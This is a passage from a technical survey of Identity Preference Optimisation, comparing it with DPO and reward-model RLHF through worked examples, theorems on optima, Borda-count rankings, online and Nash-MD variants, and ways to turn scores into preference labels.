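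Published versions of the loss differ in scale. Azar and colleagues multiply the squared error by β, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* moves β inside the square, as (β·h − ½)². All versions have the same minimum, but their gradients differ. At the start of training, when h is 0, the gradient with respect to h has magnitude 1/β in the plain version, 1 in the version with β in front, and β in the survey's version. A learning rate that works for one version may therefore fail with another, at least under plain gradient descent.

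The squared error can also make training less stable. In DPO, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap never exceeds β in size, while in IPO it grows in proportion to the gap's distance from its target. Hu, Kong and colleagues point out that both the target, 1/(2β), and the reference policy's log-ratio for a pair can be arbitrarily large. At β = 0.01, for instance, every pair starts 50 units away from its target.

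### When the optimum is unique

The IPO optimum π* minimises the regression loss L. Theorem 2 in the IPO paper assumes that μ and π_ref give positive probability to exactly the same responses. It proves that π* is then the only minimum of L, local or global, among policies that also give positive probability to exactly those responses.

The proof gives each response its own adjustable number, a logit, and obtains the policy by exponentiating the logits and rescaling them. The gap is a difference of two logits plus a constant, so the loss is quadratic in the logits and has no false minima. Its curvature comes from the sum

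Σ_{y,y′} μ(y) · μ(y′) · (s(y) − s(y′))²

where s(y) is the logit of y. The sum is flat in only one direction, which is adding the same number to every logit, and this leaves the policy unchanged. The argument covers a table with one entry per response. A neural network's loss is not quadratic in its weights, so for a language model the theorem identifies the target without guaranteeing that training reaches it.

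Azar and colleagues show why the condition matters using an example with three actions, their term for responses in such toy problems. The reference policy is uniform over y1, y2 and y3, but μ draws only y1 and y2, each half the time. The loss then depends only on the ratio π(y1)/π(y2), so every policy with the optimal ratio minimises it.

For example, suppose raters always prefer y1 to y2 and β is 0.5, so the right ratio of y1's probability to y2's is e, or about 2.7. A policy has zero loss if it writes y1 73% of the time, y2 27% of the time and never writes y3. It also has zero loss if it writes y1 7.3% of the time, y2 2.7% and y3 the remaining 90%. Raters might detest y3, but the data can't show this because no pair includes y3.

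Preference datasets for language models are much closer to this counterexample than to the theorem's assumptions. When a dataset has two responses to a prompt, every other response the model could write is missing from the data, like y3.

### Two responses

The simplest comparison of IPO with DPO has two responses, y1 and y2, a uniform reference policy and a uniform μ. Raters always prefer y1. Its win probability is 3/4, since it meets itself half the time, and that of y2 is 1/4. The optimal gap is (3/4 − 1/4)/β = 1/(2β), so IPO gives

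π(y1) = σ(1/(2β))

This probability approaches one half, its value under the reference policy, as β grows, and approaches 1 as β shrinks to zero. DPO gives π(y1) = 1 at every β.

If only 80% of raters prefer y1, the IPO gap falls to 0.3/β and the DPO gap becomes finite, at log 4/β or about 1.39/β. The probabilities of y1 at the two optima are then as follows:

| β | IPO, 80% prefer y1 | DPO, 80% prefer y1 | IPO, all prefer y1 | DPO, all prefer y1 |
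|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | over 99.9% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 57% | 80% | 62% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 53% | 51% | 100% |

DPO responds to β as long as the data show some disagreement. With only one label, however, a pair on which raters split 80 to 20 looks unanimous, and the last two columns apply to whichever response won that comparison. If y1 won, failing to record the disagreement raises its probability at β = 1 from 57% to 62% under IPO, and from 80% to 100% under DPO. IPO keeps the increase smaller but does not recover the information that the single label lacks.

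The table also shows that the same β regularises the two methods by different amounts. IPO stays closer to the reference policy in every row, so comparing them at equal β favours IPO when the goal is to stay close to that policy.

### Experiments with three or more actions

Azar and colleagues then trained policies on sampled preferences. Each policy was a softmax over three parameters, one for each of the actions y_a, y_b and y_c. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs, and repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

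The first dataset, D1, contains one comparison for each pair of actions: y_a beat y_b, y_b beat y_c and y_a beat y_c. (The only other possible outcome, apart from renaming the actions, is a cycle.) DPO converged to always choosing y_a at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. D1 has the same structure as the example with A, B and C, so its IPO optimum is easy to calculate. With a uniform reference, the probabilities of y_a, y_b and y_c are about 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1.

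In the second experiment, on actions that never win, Azar and colleagues report that DPO pushed the probability of such an action to zero regardless of β, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on β. They consider this case more common in practice, because a small dataset drawn from a huge number of possible responses will contain many responses that appear only once and lose.

The dataset printed for this experiment, D3, cannot have produced that result. It consists of two pairs, one in which y_a beat y_b and one in which y_b beat y_a. Neither pair includes y_c, so neither loss constrains it, and DPO would give y_a and y_b equal odds relative to the reference. This is probably a misprint. Adding a pair in which y_c lost to y_b would fit the description, and the claim holds on that dataset, since DPO drives y_c to zero while IPO sets a gap of 1/(2β) between y_b and y_c.

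A larger test in the appendix supports the same conclusion without depending on D3. Raters are indifferent between all 1,000 actions, so the right answer is the uniform reference policy. Azar and colleagues drew 1,000 comparisons at random, so each action appears in two on average, and about 230 actions appear but lose every time. DPO concentrated its probability on a few actions that had won by chance and gave almost none to those that had only lost, and increasing β barely helped. IPO also failed at low β, but came close to uniform as β increased. In a version with 100 actions and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the right answer as the data grew, but IPO needed only a fraction of the comparisons that DPO did.

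This test favours IPO because the correct policy is the reference policy, so the method that stays closer to it will do better. The test shows that β works as intended in IPO, but it provides little evidence of how well IPO learns from real preferences.

Hu, Kong and colleagues ran a three-action test with known preferences that were not unanimous. They labelled the pairs with a Bradley-Terry model that gave the actions strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. DPO now behaved much like IPO: both returned to the reference policy at large β, and both put nearly all their probability on the best action at β = 0.00001. This agrees with two results they prove. As β varies, DPO moves between the reference policy and the single best response, provided every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. IPO does the same without that condition. IPO's advantage in the earlier experiments therefore comes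 from unanimous labels, and it should shrink as each pair receives more verdicts. Hu, Kong and colleagues also note that the IPO paper contains no test on real data. Its policies are all tables with one number per action, so no response shares parameters with another.

### What the loss does not control

According to Azar and colleagues, IPO always regularises its solution towards the reference policy. But like the DPO loss, the IPO loss depends only on the gap between two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference policy. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, observe that both probabilities can therefore still move far from their reference values.

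Suppose the reference policy gives the winner and the loser 10% each and spreads the other 80% over other responses. At β = 0.5 the target gap is 1. One policy that meets it gives the winner 14.6% and the loser 5.4%, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.02. Another policy gives the winner 0.15% and the loser 0.05%, and moves the rest of their probability to the other responses, so it rarely produces the response that the raters preferred. The IPO loss is zero for both policies, although the second has a KL divergence of at least 0.21, roughly ten times as high.

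The uniqueness theorem excludes this when μ covers every response, but Jiang and colleagues consider a lack of constraints the normal case. How far the policy drifts during training then depends on the model and the optimiser. If the policy is a table of logits, gradient descent from the reference never changes the logits of responses outside the data. A language model uses the same weights for all responses, so an update on one pair can shift the probability of any text. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a term that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to the reference model's training data. This term acts on individual probabilities and needs no new samples.

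The bounded target has a cost of its own. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that if

log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) < −1/(2β)

then a policy with zero IPO loss on the pair still considers the loser more likely than the winner. The reason is that IPO adds 1/(2β) to the reference policy's log-ratio, and the sum remains negative. If the reference gives the winner a log-probability of −45 and the loser −40, the log-ratio is −5. At β = 0.5, perfect training raises it to −4, and the policy remains about 55 times as likely to write the loser. Reversing the order would take a β below 0.1, and that β would apply to every other pair as well.

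Reference policies often give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested 14 open models on the test set of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, and each model gave the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one in between 45.5% and 46.7% of pairs. Length explains part of this, since preferred responses tend to be longer and a longer text has a lower total probability. With probabilities normalised for length, the figures rose to between 49.5% and 52.9%, which is still close to chance.

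DPO has no such ceiling in theory, but it did little better in practice. When the same group trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on these dialogues, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered training pairs when validation loss was lowest. They did not run this experiment with IPO.

Leaving a pair in the wrong order is not necessarily a fault, because a KL penalty is meant to preserve some of the reference policy's preferences. The exact optimum of any KL-regularised objective can therefore keep a loser ahead of a winner. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend using the ordering to measure model quality. They suggest that developers who want to correct the order replace the constant 1/(2β) with a margin for each pair that depends on the reference policy's log-ratio.

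## What IPO optimises compared with RLHF using a reward model

RLHF and IPO both maximise an expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, but they use different rewards. RLHF uses the reward r that best explains the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. IPO uses the win probability p(y ≻ μ), the chance that a rater prefers y to a response drawn from μ. Hu, Kong and colleagues describe IPO as the RLHF objective with a different reward, and take μ to be the reference policy.

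### The two rewards

The Bradley-Terry reward has no upper or lower limit, and it magnifies small differences between responses that almost always win. The win probability stays between 0 and 1, and a gain of one percentage point counts the same at any level.

Reinforcement learning can maximise the win probability without a special loss. Azar and colleagues note that the standard approach would be to use p(y ≻ μ) as the reward. A preference model could compare each new response with several responses sampled from μ and use the share of wins as an estimate of the reward. This takes a lot of computation, and the estimate is rough. With 16 yes-or-no comparisons, its standard error can be as high as 0.125.

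The IPO loss reaches the same optimum directly when its assumptions hold. However, it can optimise only this reward, not a pass rate or an entailment score.

### Why both rewards rank responses in the same order

The two rewards are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Suppose raters compare pairs drawn independently from μ, the data are unlimited, and the reward model can assign any number to any response. For a single prompt, the Bradley-Terry loss is then

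−E_{y,y′∼μ}[ p(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + p(y′ ≻ y) · log σ(r(y′) − r(y)) ]

If a best fit with finite rewards exists, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero there. This gives

E_{y′∼μ}[ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) ] = p(y ≻ μ)

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives the equivalent gradient for DPO, in which β times the log-ratio gap replaces the reward difference.

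The left side is the win probability the fitted model predicts for y, and the right side is y's true win probability. The fitted model correctly predicts how often each response wins overall, though its predictions for individual pairs may be wrong.

If y has a higher fitted reward than z, the model gives y a better chance than z against every opponent, and so a higher win probability overall. The fitted reward and the win probability therefore put all responses in the same order, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false.

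The spacing is different. The logistic function never has a slope of more than 1/4, so

r(y) − r(z) ≥ 4 · ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(z ≻ μ) )

whenever y ranks above z. At the same β, RLHF moves the odds between two responses at least four times as far from the reference policy as IPO does, measured on a log scale. The factor is close to four when raters are nearly indifferent, in which case RLHF with a KL weight of 4β produces almost the same policy as IPO with a weight of β. It grows as preferences become more one-sided. For two responses with an 80 to 20 split, the reward difference is 1.39 and the win probabilities differ by 0.3, so the factor is 4.6.

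The result depends on the pairs being independent draws from μ. If the dataset compares some pairs far more often than μ would, the two methods can rank responses differently. In addition, a real reward model is a neural network that cannot set each response's reward separately, so it satisfies the condition only approximately.

### The Borda count

Voting theory has a name for this ranking. In an election by Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate receives one point for every rival placed below it. Divided by the number of voters, a candidate's total is the sum of its win probabilities against each rival. If μ produces K responses equally often, then

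p(y ≻ μ) = ( Borda count of y + ½ ) / K

where the ½ comes from y meeting itself. IPO's reward is thus a rescaled Borda count. If μ is not uniform, it is a weighted count in which common opponents matter more.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the corresponding result for reward models, that Bradley-Terry preference learning ranks responses by Borda count. The theorem describes how the reward model aggregates over hidden context, such as differences between raters that the data do not record. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof for unlimited data. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) adds that RLHF without a KL penalty always picks the response with the highest Borda count. As β shrinks to zero, IPO with a uniform μ approaches the same choice.

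Both methods therefore share the weaknesses of the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can rank another option above a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. A beats both rivals, but its Borda count is 1.02, while B's is 1.48 because B beats C so heavily. With a uniform μ, RLHF and IPO both give B the higher reward.

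### The four-action example

Azar and colleagues give an example in which DPO and IPO choose different actions. The first columns of the table show the probabilities in their example that each row's action beats each column's action. The remaining columns follow from these probabilities if μ and the reference policy are uniform. The fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are shown relative to y2's reward, which is the lowest.

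| Action | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Win probability | Fitted reward | IPO optimum, β = 0.1 | RLHF optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 | 0.52 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 | 0 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.26 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 | 1.37 | 78% | over 99.9% |

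The first three actions form a cycle, so no set of Bradley-Terry rewards reproduces these preferences exactly. The rankings by win probability and by fitted reward must still agree, and both put y4 first. The differences between fitted rewards are about 4.3 to 4.5 times the differences between win probabilities, so RLHF concentrates on y4 much more strongly than IPO does.

Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO picks y4 but DPO picks y1. They say the 99% probability that y1 beats y2 skews DPO's preference towards y1. However, DPO's calculated optimum favours y4 at every β. All the preferences lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a finite best fit exists, and by the paper's Proposition 4, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with that fit. Maximising the average log-odds of winning, their general form of the RLHF objective, would also favour y4, which averages 0.82 against 0.60 for y1.

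### What a reward model adds and what it costs

According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF relies on two approximations. It assumes that a single score for each response can replace preferences between pairs of responses, and that a reward model trained on collected responses stays accurate on responses the policy generates later. DPO avoids the second assumption, and IPO avoids both. But removing the reward model also loses some benefits.

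An underfitted reward model accidentally regularises RLHF by keeping the rewards finite, as described in the previous section. Suppose there are two responses, y1 and y2, and raters always prefer y1. Adding 0.05 · (r(y1)² + r(y2)²) to the Bradley-Terry loss reduces the loss-minimising difference in reward from infinity to 2.1. With a uniform reference policy, the optimal RLHF policy then produces y1 89% of the time at β = 1 and 55% of the time at β = 10. The optimal DPO policy produces y1 100% of the time at both values.

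The reward model's own penalty now affects how closely the policy follows the reference. Reducing the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the difference in reward to 3.9. IPO's bound does not depend on a second setting like this. The penalty does not change the ranking, however, because the proof in *Distributional Preference Learning* covers reward models with a squared penalty. An underfitted reward model can therefore order responses correctly while understating the differences between them.

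Azar and colleagues support their explanation by citing earlier work in which regularising the reward model was important. Their own experiments compare only DPO and IPO, so they do not show how much of RLHF's robustness comes from underfitting.

A reward model can also score responses that no rater has seen, and reinforcement learning then raises or lowers their probability according to the score. The IPO loss does not constrain such responses. Calandriello and colleagues warn that offline training can produce a policy that has a low loss but prefers bad responses from outside the data.

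That number may be wrong, though. Reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates, and the policy's outputs can move further from the training data as its score improves. The Cohere reward model described earlier misranked 27% of validation pairs, even though those summaries had not been optimised against it. Calandriello and colleagues cite ensembles of reward models as a way to reduce the problem. Offline IPO avoids exploiting a reward model because it doesn't use one, but it trains without feedback on the policy's own outputs.

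### How the sampling distribution changes the reward

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the best-fitting reward model recovers the raters' underlying rewards for any μ that covers every response. The target of RLHF then does not depend on how developers sampled the data, whereas the target of IPO does, because its reward is defined using μ.

Suppose A has a Bradley-Terry reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. If nearly all responses from μ are poor, with a reward of −5, A and B both win more than 99% of their comparisons. Their win probabilities differ by only 0.004, so at β = 0.1 IPO multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.04. If the responses from μ instead have a reward of 0.5, A wins 62% of the time and B wins 38%, and IPO multiplies the odds by about 12. RLHF multiplies them by about 22,000 in both cases. IPO therefore does little to separate two good responses when nearly all the responses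 they are compared with are poor.

Chen, He and colleagues prove a more general version of this effect. They call preferences strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked so that a larger gap in rank never means a weaker preference. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model always have this property. When preferences have it, IPO preserves the ranking under any μ. But if a pair of responses meets a further condition, moving μ towards the better responses makes IPO separate the pair more strongly.

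The condition holds, for instance, when a few good responses compete with each other and many poor ones lose to all of them. If 10 of 10,000 responses are good and the rest are at least 6 reward units below them, differences of 0.03 between the good responses are enough. Sampling from a better model therefore helps IPO distinguish between good responses, but makes the output less varied.

When preferences are not strongly transitive, μ can also change the ranking. In the earlier example, where A beats both B and C by 51% to 49%, B's advantage comes entirely from its wins over C. If μ produces C less than about 2% of the time, A has the highest win probability, even though the raters' preferences are the same. The same reversal happens in RLHF, because its fitted reward follows the same ranking.

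Chen, He and colleagues show that no fixed μ makes IPO put the Condorcet winner first for every possible set of preferences, but that for any particular set with a Condorcet winner, some μ does. The distributions in their proof favour responses that raters prefer. They consider such distributions plausible in practice because a well-trained model produces good responses more often than a uniform sampler would. They also prove that for some transitive preferences, no μ that covers every response makes IPO get the whole order right.

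### Online IPO and Nash-MD

Calandriello and colleagues draw the pairs from the policy being trained instead of choosing μ in advance, and call this online IPO. The loss is the same squared error, but the policy generates two new responses to each prompt at every step. The gradient holds these responses fixed, so it omits the policy's effect on which responses are sampled.

Because μ is now the policy itself, training can only come to rest at a policy that satisfies

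π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( p(y ≻ π)/β )

This condition also describes the equilibrium of a game. Two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that its response wins, minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference policy, plus β times the opponent's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the stationary policy of online IPO is the equilibrium of this game. They also prove that online IPO's average update points in the same direction as the update from self-play, in which a policy improves its payoff against a copy of itself.

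In the example with A, B and C, offline IPO with a uniform μ and a uniform reference policy trains a policy that produces B 95% of the time and A 4% at β = 0.05. At the equilibrium, A has 54% and B has 46%. C has less than 1%, so responses are rarely compared with C, and B gains little from being preferred to it.

Munos and colleagues had already proposed a method for finding such equilibria in 2023, called Nash-MD (for "mirror descent"). Its policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG, draws one response from the current policy and an opponent from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

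π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−m) · π_ref(y)^m

where m is between 0 and 1. At m = 0, this is self-play, so its expected update has the same direction as that of online IPO. The two methods differ in how they use a pair. Nash-MD-PG updates the probability of only one response, while online IPO raises one and lowers the other, which can make the gradient estimate less noisy.

IPO-MD combines the two by applying the IPO loss to pairs in which both responses come from the mixture. Calandriello and colleagues show that IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG have the same fixed point for any m, although their gradients differ when m is above zero. At that fixed point, the mixture of the trained policy and the reference is the equilibrium of the game with KL weight β/(1 − m). Sampling whole responses from the exact mixture is not feasible, so the implementation mixes the two models' logits token by token, which gives a slightly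 different distribution.

Online IPO differs from online DPO. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO. With only two responses, online DPO and online IPO share a stationary point only if raters are evenly split between them.

All the online methods need some way to judge each new pair of responses. Calandriello and colleagues use a preference model trained on human comparisons, so online IPO again relies on a learned model whose errors the policy can exploit, though that model's output is bounded because it is a probability.

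### Repeated rounds of training

Many developers alternate between sampling from the current model and retraining, instead of drawing new pairs at every step. Chen, He and colleagues model this by solving IPO exactly in each round. A share λ of the next round's samples comes from the latest policy, and a parameter α sets how far the reference policy moves towards it. At α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and at α = 1 the latest policy becomes the new reference.

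The process can fail to converge if preferences are cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. With a fixed reference and all samples from the latest policy, the probabilities oscillate whenever β is below 0.23, unless the process starts exactly at the balanced policy. At α = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.53, and at α = 1 the process is unstable at any β. A larger β, a more stable reference or more samples from a fixed source can restore convergence.

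Strongly transitive preferences cause the opposite problem when α = 1. Each round increases the best response's lead, and the KL penalty limits only the change within that round, so the policy eventually produces only that response. Keeping α below 1 prevents complete collapse, but the final policy can still come arbitrarily close to it if β is small enough.

Chen, He and colleagues tested this with simulated policies over four responses each, using ratings from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. They ran 3,000 rounds on 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences. A larger α or a smaller β increased the average oscillation in the cyclic sets and made policies in the transitive sets nearly deterministic. The cycles are partly artificial, because the simulation compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality. The researchers also did not train any language models in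 this test.

### Experimental comparisons

Calandriello and colleagues compared the online methods on summarisation in 2024. Each policy started as a T5 model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned to write summaries. They trained the reward and preference models, which had 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained the policies on news articles from XSum and used Google's PaLM 2 to judge the policies' summaries of other XSum articles. Each result in the table averages nine comparisons of 2,000 prompts each, from three training runs per method. "RL" is a policy-gradient method that maximises the Bradley-Terry reward.

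| Online method | Wins against RL | Wins against DPO | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 79.1% | 60.8% | 1 |
| IPO-MD | 77.8% | 60.0% | 1 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.9% | 48.0% | 0.008 |
| SLiC | 72.8% | 50.7% | 10 |
| DPO | 72.7% | – | 5 |
| RL | – | 27.3% | 0.05 |

IPO and IPO-MD beat all the other methods, and the difference between the two was within the variation across runs. The 79% win rate against RL is weak evidence that the win probability is a better reward than the Bradley-Terry one. The researchers chose the RL checkpoint by its performance against the supervised model after 10,000 steps, but they chose the other methods' checkpoints, from up to 30,000 steps, by how well they beat that RL checkpoint. DPO and SLiC also beat the RL checkpoint by a wide margin.

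The comparison with DPO is fairer, since both methods used the same preference model and the same selection procedure. Both losses weighted the two possible outcomes of each pair by the preference model's probabilities, so IPO's lead is unlikely to come from its main theoretical advantage, which is better handling of single, unanimous labels. The best β was five times as high for DPO as for IPO, which is close to the difference in scale between their rewards, although the search covered only five values.

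IPO-MD beat Nash-MD-PG 61% of the time, even though the two methods have the same fixed points at equal settings. Each method ran at its own best β, and these values were far apart, so the runs had different targets and the win rate can't be attributed to the loss alone.

The online versions of IPO and DPO clearly outperformed the offline ones. Calandriello and colleagues say their setting strongly favours online methods because the starting policy could already write good summaries. They also acknowledge that they tested only one small model on one task.

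Later studies have used larger models. Hu, Kong and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues and on film reviews, and found that their own losses beat both DPO and IPO, with GPT-4 judging the dialogues. Their losses are designed to match the spread of raters' preferences as β shrinks, whereas IPO and DPO converge on a single response. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compared methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. IPO was a strong baseline on the Llama model, but a version of DPO that also used numerical ratings had a high win rate against the other methods on all three models.

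IPO-MD has also been used in safety training. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train an attacker model to rewrite prompts and a defender model to answer them safely. They use a judge model to compare two outputs at a time, because they consider judges better at choosing between responses than at scoring them accurately. One version uses the IPO-MD loss for both models, but samples from a moving average of each model instead of the geometric mixture. They apply the same sampling method to the DPO loss, and report that training on these samples was significantly more stable than training purely on-policy.

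## What is lost when scores are converted into preference pairs

A developer who already has scores can still use DPO or IPO, usually by sampling several responses to a prompt, scoring them, and labelling a higher-scoring response as the winner over a lower-scoring one. Flet-Berliac and colleagues claim that direct alignment methods cannot optimise arbitrary rewards. That claim can mean several things, and whether this method works bears on it.

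The claim that DPO cannot optimise arbitrary rewards is false if it means that the policy cannot represent the optimum for some rewards, because every reward has an optimal policy and a flexible enough model can represent it. The claim is true of both DPO and IPO if it means that the loss cannot take a score as input. A stronger claim is that no way of labelling pairs can lead to the optimum. This is false for DPO given enough data, but the developer has to generate the labels from the scores in a particular way, and just ranking the responses does not work.

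### Three programs ranked by pass rate

Suppose a model can write three programs. A passes all the tests, B passes 90% of them and C passes none. The reference policy writes each program a third of the time, μ is also uniform, and β is 0.5. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the three probabilities by exp(2), exp(1.8) and exp(0), or 7.39, 6.05 and 1, and then rescales them to sum to 1. The table compares the result with the optima of DPO and IPO when the developer labels every pair and always prefers the program with the higher pass rate. The last column uses labels decided by a random draw, as the next subsection explains.

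| Program | Pass rate | Reward optimum | DPO, ranked pairs | IPO, ranked pairs | DPO, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 51% | 100% | 56% | 51% |
| B | 90% | 42% | 0% | 29% | 42% |
| C | 0% | 7% | 0% | 15% | 7% |

A wins every comparison, so DPO tends towards writing A every time at any β, as it does when raters are unanimous. This is the best possible result for a developer who cares only about the pass rate, but a developer who sets β to 0.5 also wants to stay near the reference policy. On the KL-regularised objective J, always writing A scores 0.45, less than the 0.63 of the untrained reference policy. The optimum scores 0.79 and the IPO policy 0.76. DPO would also choose A every time if the programs passed 12%, 11% and 10% of the tests, although the optimal policy would then barely differ from the reference.

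IPO stays closer to the optimum, but it spaces the programs evenly because its rewards are the win probabilities 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, whatever the scores. The reward optimum has gaps of 0.2 between A and B and 1.8 between B and C, while IPO makes both gaps 0.67. Changing β rescales both gaps together, so it cannot restore the spacing. At β = 1.67, IPO gets the odds between A and B right but makes B only 1.2 times as likely as C, instead of six times, and at β = 0.185 it gets the odds between B and C right but makes A six times as likely as B, instead of 1.2 times.

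### Random and soft labels

DPO can recover the reward optimum if the lower-scoring program sometimes wins. Suppose a program with score R beats one with score R′ with probability σ(R − R′). A then beats B 52.5% of the time, B beats C 71.1% of the time and A beats C 73.1% of the time. These labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the pass rate as the hidden reward, so DPO's optimum is the reward optimum.

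A soft label achieves the same thing without a random draw. It replaces the verdict with a number c between 0 and 1, used as the preference probability for that pair, so the loss is smallest when β·h is log(c/(1 − c)). *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods by their target value of β·h, which is infinite for DPO, 1/2 for IPO and log(c/(1 − c)) for the soft-label loss. Setting c to σ(R − R′) makes the target equal to the difference in scores. Using the same c for every pair does not help, because the three programs would again be evenly spaced, as they are under IPO.

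Computing σ(R − R′) requires the scores, so a developer who kept only the ranking cannot make this repair. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes other ways to obtain soft labels, such as asking a language model to judge the same pair repeatedly and averaging its verdicts. But that average measures how consistently the judge prefers one response rather than how much better that response scores. A judge could prefer A to B every time even though the pass rates differ by only 0.1.

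Estimating a score difference from random labels also takes many of them. A beats B only 52.5% of the time, and with 400 labels for that pair, the standard error of the estimated score difference is 0.1, as large as the difference itself. Flet-Berliac and colleagues, who used a reward model to rank the pairs in their language-model experiments, say that DPO would need to observe several rankings of the same responses to converge to the right policy. But a fixed reward model produces the same ranking every time, so repeating it adds no information. They also describe these rankings as following the Bradley-Terry model, which would require the lower-scoring response to win at the rate given by σ(R − R′).

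The developer must also choose a scale for the scores. Drawing labels with probability σ(10 · (R − R′)) multiplies the reward that DPO optimises by ten, so β must also be ten times as large to reach the same policy. At this scale, A beats B 73% of the time, which is easier to detect, but C beats B only about once in 8,000 draws. In a realistic dataset, B would beat C every time, and DPO would again drive C's probability to zero. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* notes that for all known methods that learn only from rankings, the error bounds grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. Soft labels avoid this sampling problem because each one contains the probability itself.

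The formula used to draw the labels must also match the loss. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers labels drawn with probability R/(R + R′), another form of the Bradley-Terry model. For the three programs, DPO trained on these labels would write A 55% of the time, B 45% and C never.

IPO needs a different formula. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the developer can label the first response the winner with probability (1 + R − R′)/2. The average IPO loss for the pair is then smallest at h = (R − R′)/(2β), so running IPO at half the intended β gives exactly the reward optimum. IPO does not recover the optimum from labels drawn with σ(R − R′). Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three actions worth 2.5, 2 and 1, using 10,000 pairs and β = 0.5, and IPO produced a biased policy. A smaller β would correct part of the bias,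 because the win probabilities are closer together than the rewards. It would not correct the rest, because the logistic function flattens as reward differences grow, which distorts the spacing.

However, reproducing the preference probabilities may not produce the best text. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that soft-label losses of this kind fitted the preference distribution much better than its own method, which geometrically averages the two responses' likelihoods, but aligned the models less well. Both the geometric method and soft labels in general improved on binary labels.

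### Trade-offs between prompts

How much better one response is than another matters most when a model cannot improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement was worth 6.34 on their scale. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately but one was more formal, and the improvement was worth 0.13. A preference dataset records each improvement as one win, so the difference in their sizes is lost.

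Whitfill and Slocum also tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but by the end it had risen on 27% of the examples. DPO was therefore trading some examples off against others without any information about which mattered more.

This can make a model choose the wrong strategy. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between three coding prompts, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them:

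| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Y | 90% | 90% | 80% | 87% |
| Z | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |

Y has the best average but never comes first on a prompt. X beats each of the other strategies on two prompts out of three, so it has the highest Borda count, and RLHF, DPO and IPO all favour it when they learn from rankings. The numbers follow an example by Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, who prove a general version. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm that uses only rankings, there is a reward for which the result falls short of the best attainable policy by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model has learned. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

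The theorem assumes that there are many more prompts than the model can treat separately. It is consistent with DPO's recovery of the optimum from soft labels, because those labels contain the scores. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi recommend adding some scores to the comparisons. They cite a voting rule that keeps the shortfall within a constant factor using very few scores, a number proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

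### Pairs that are both good or both bad

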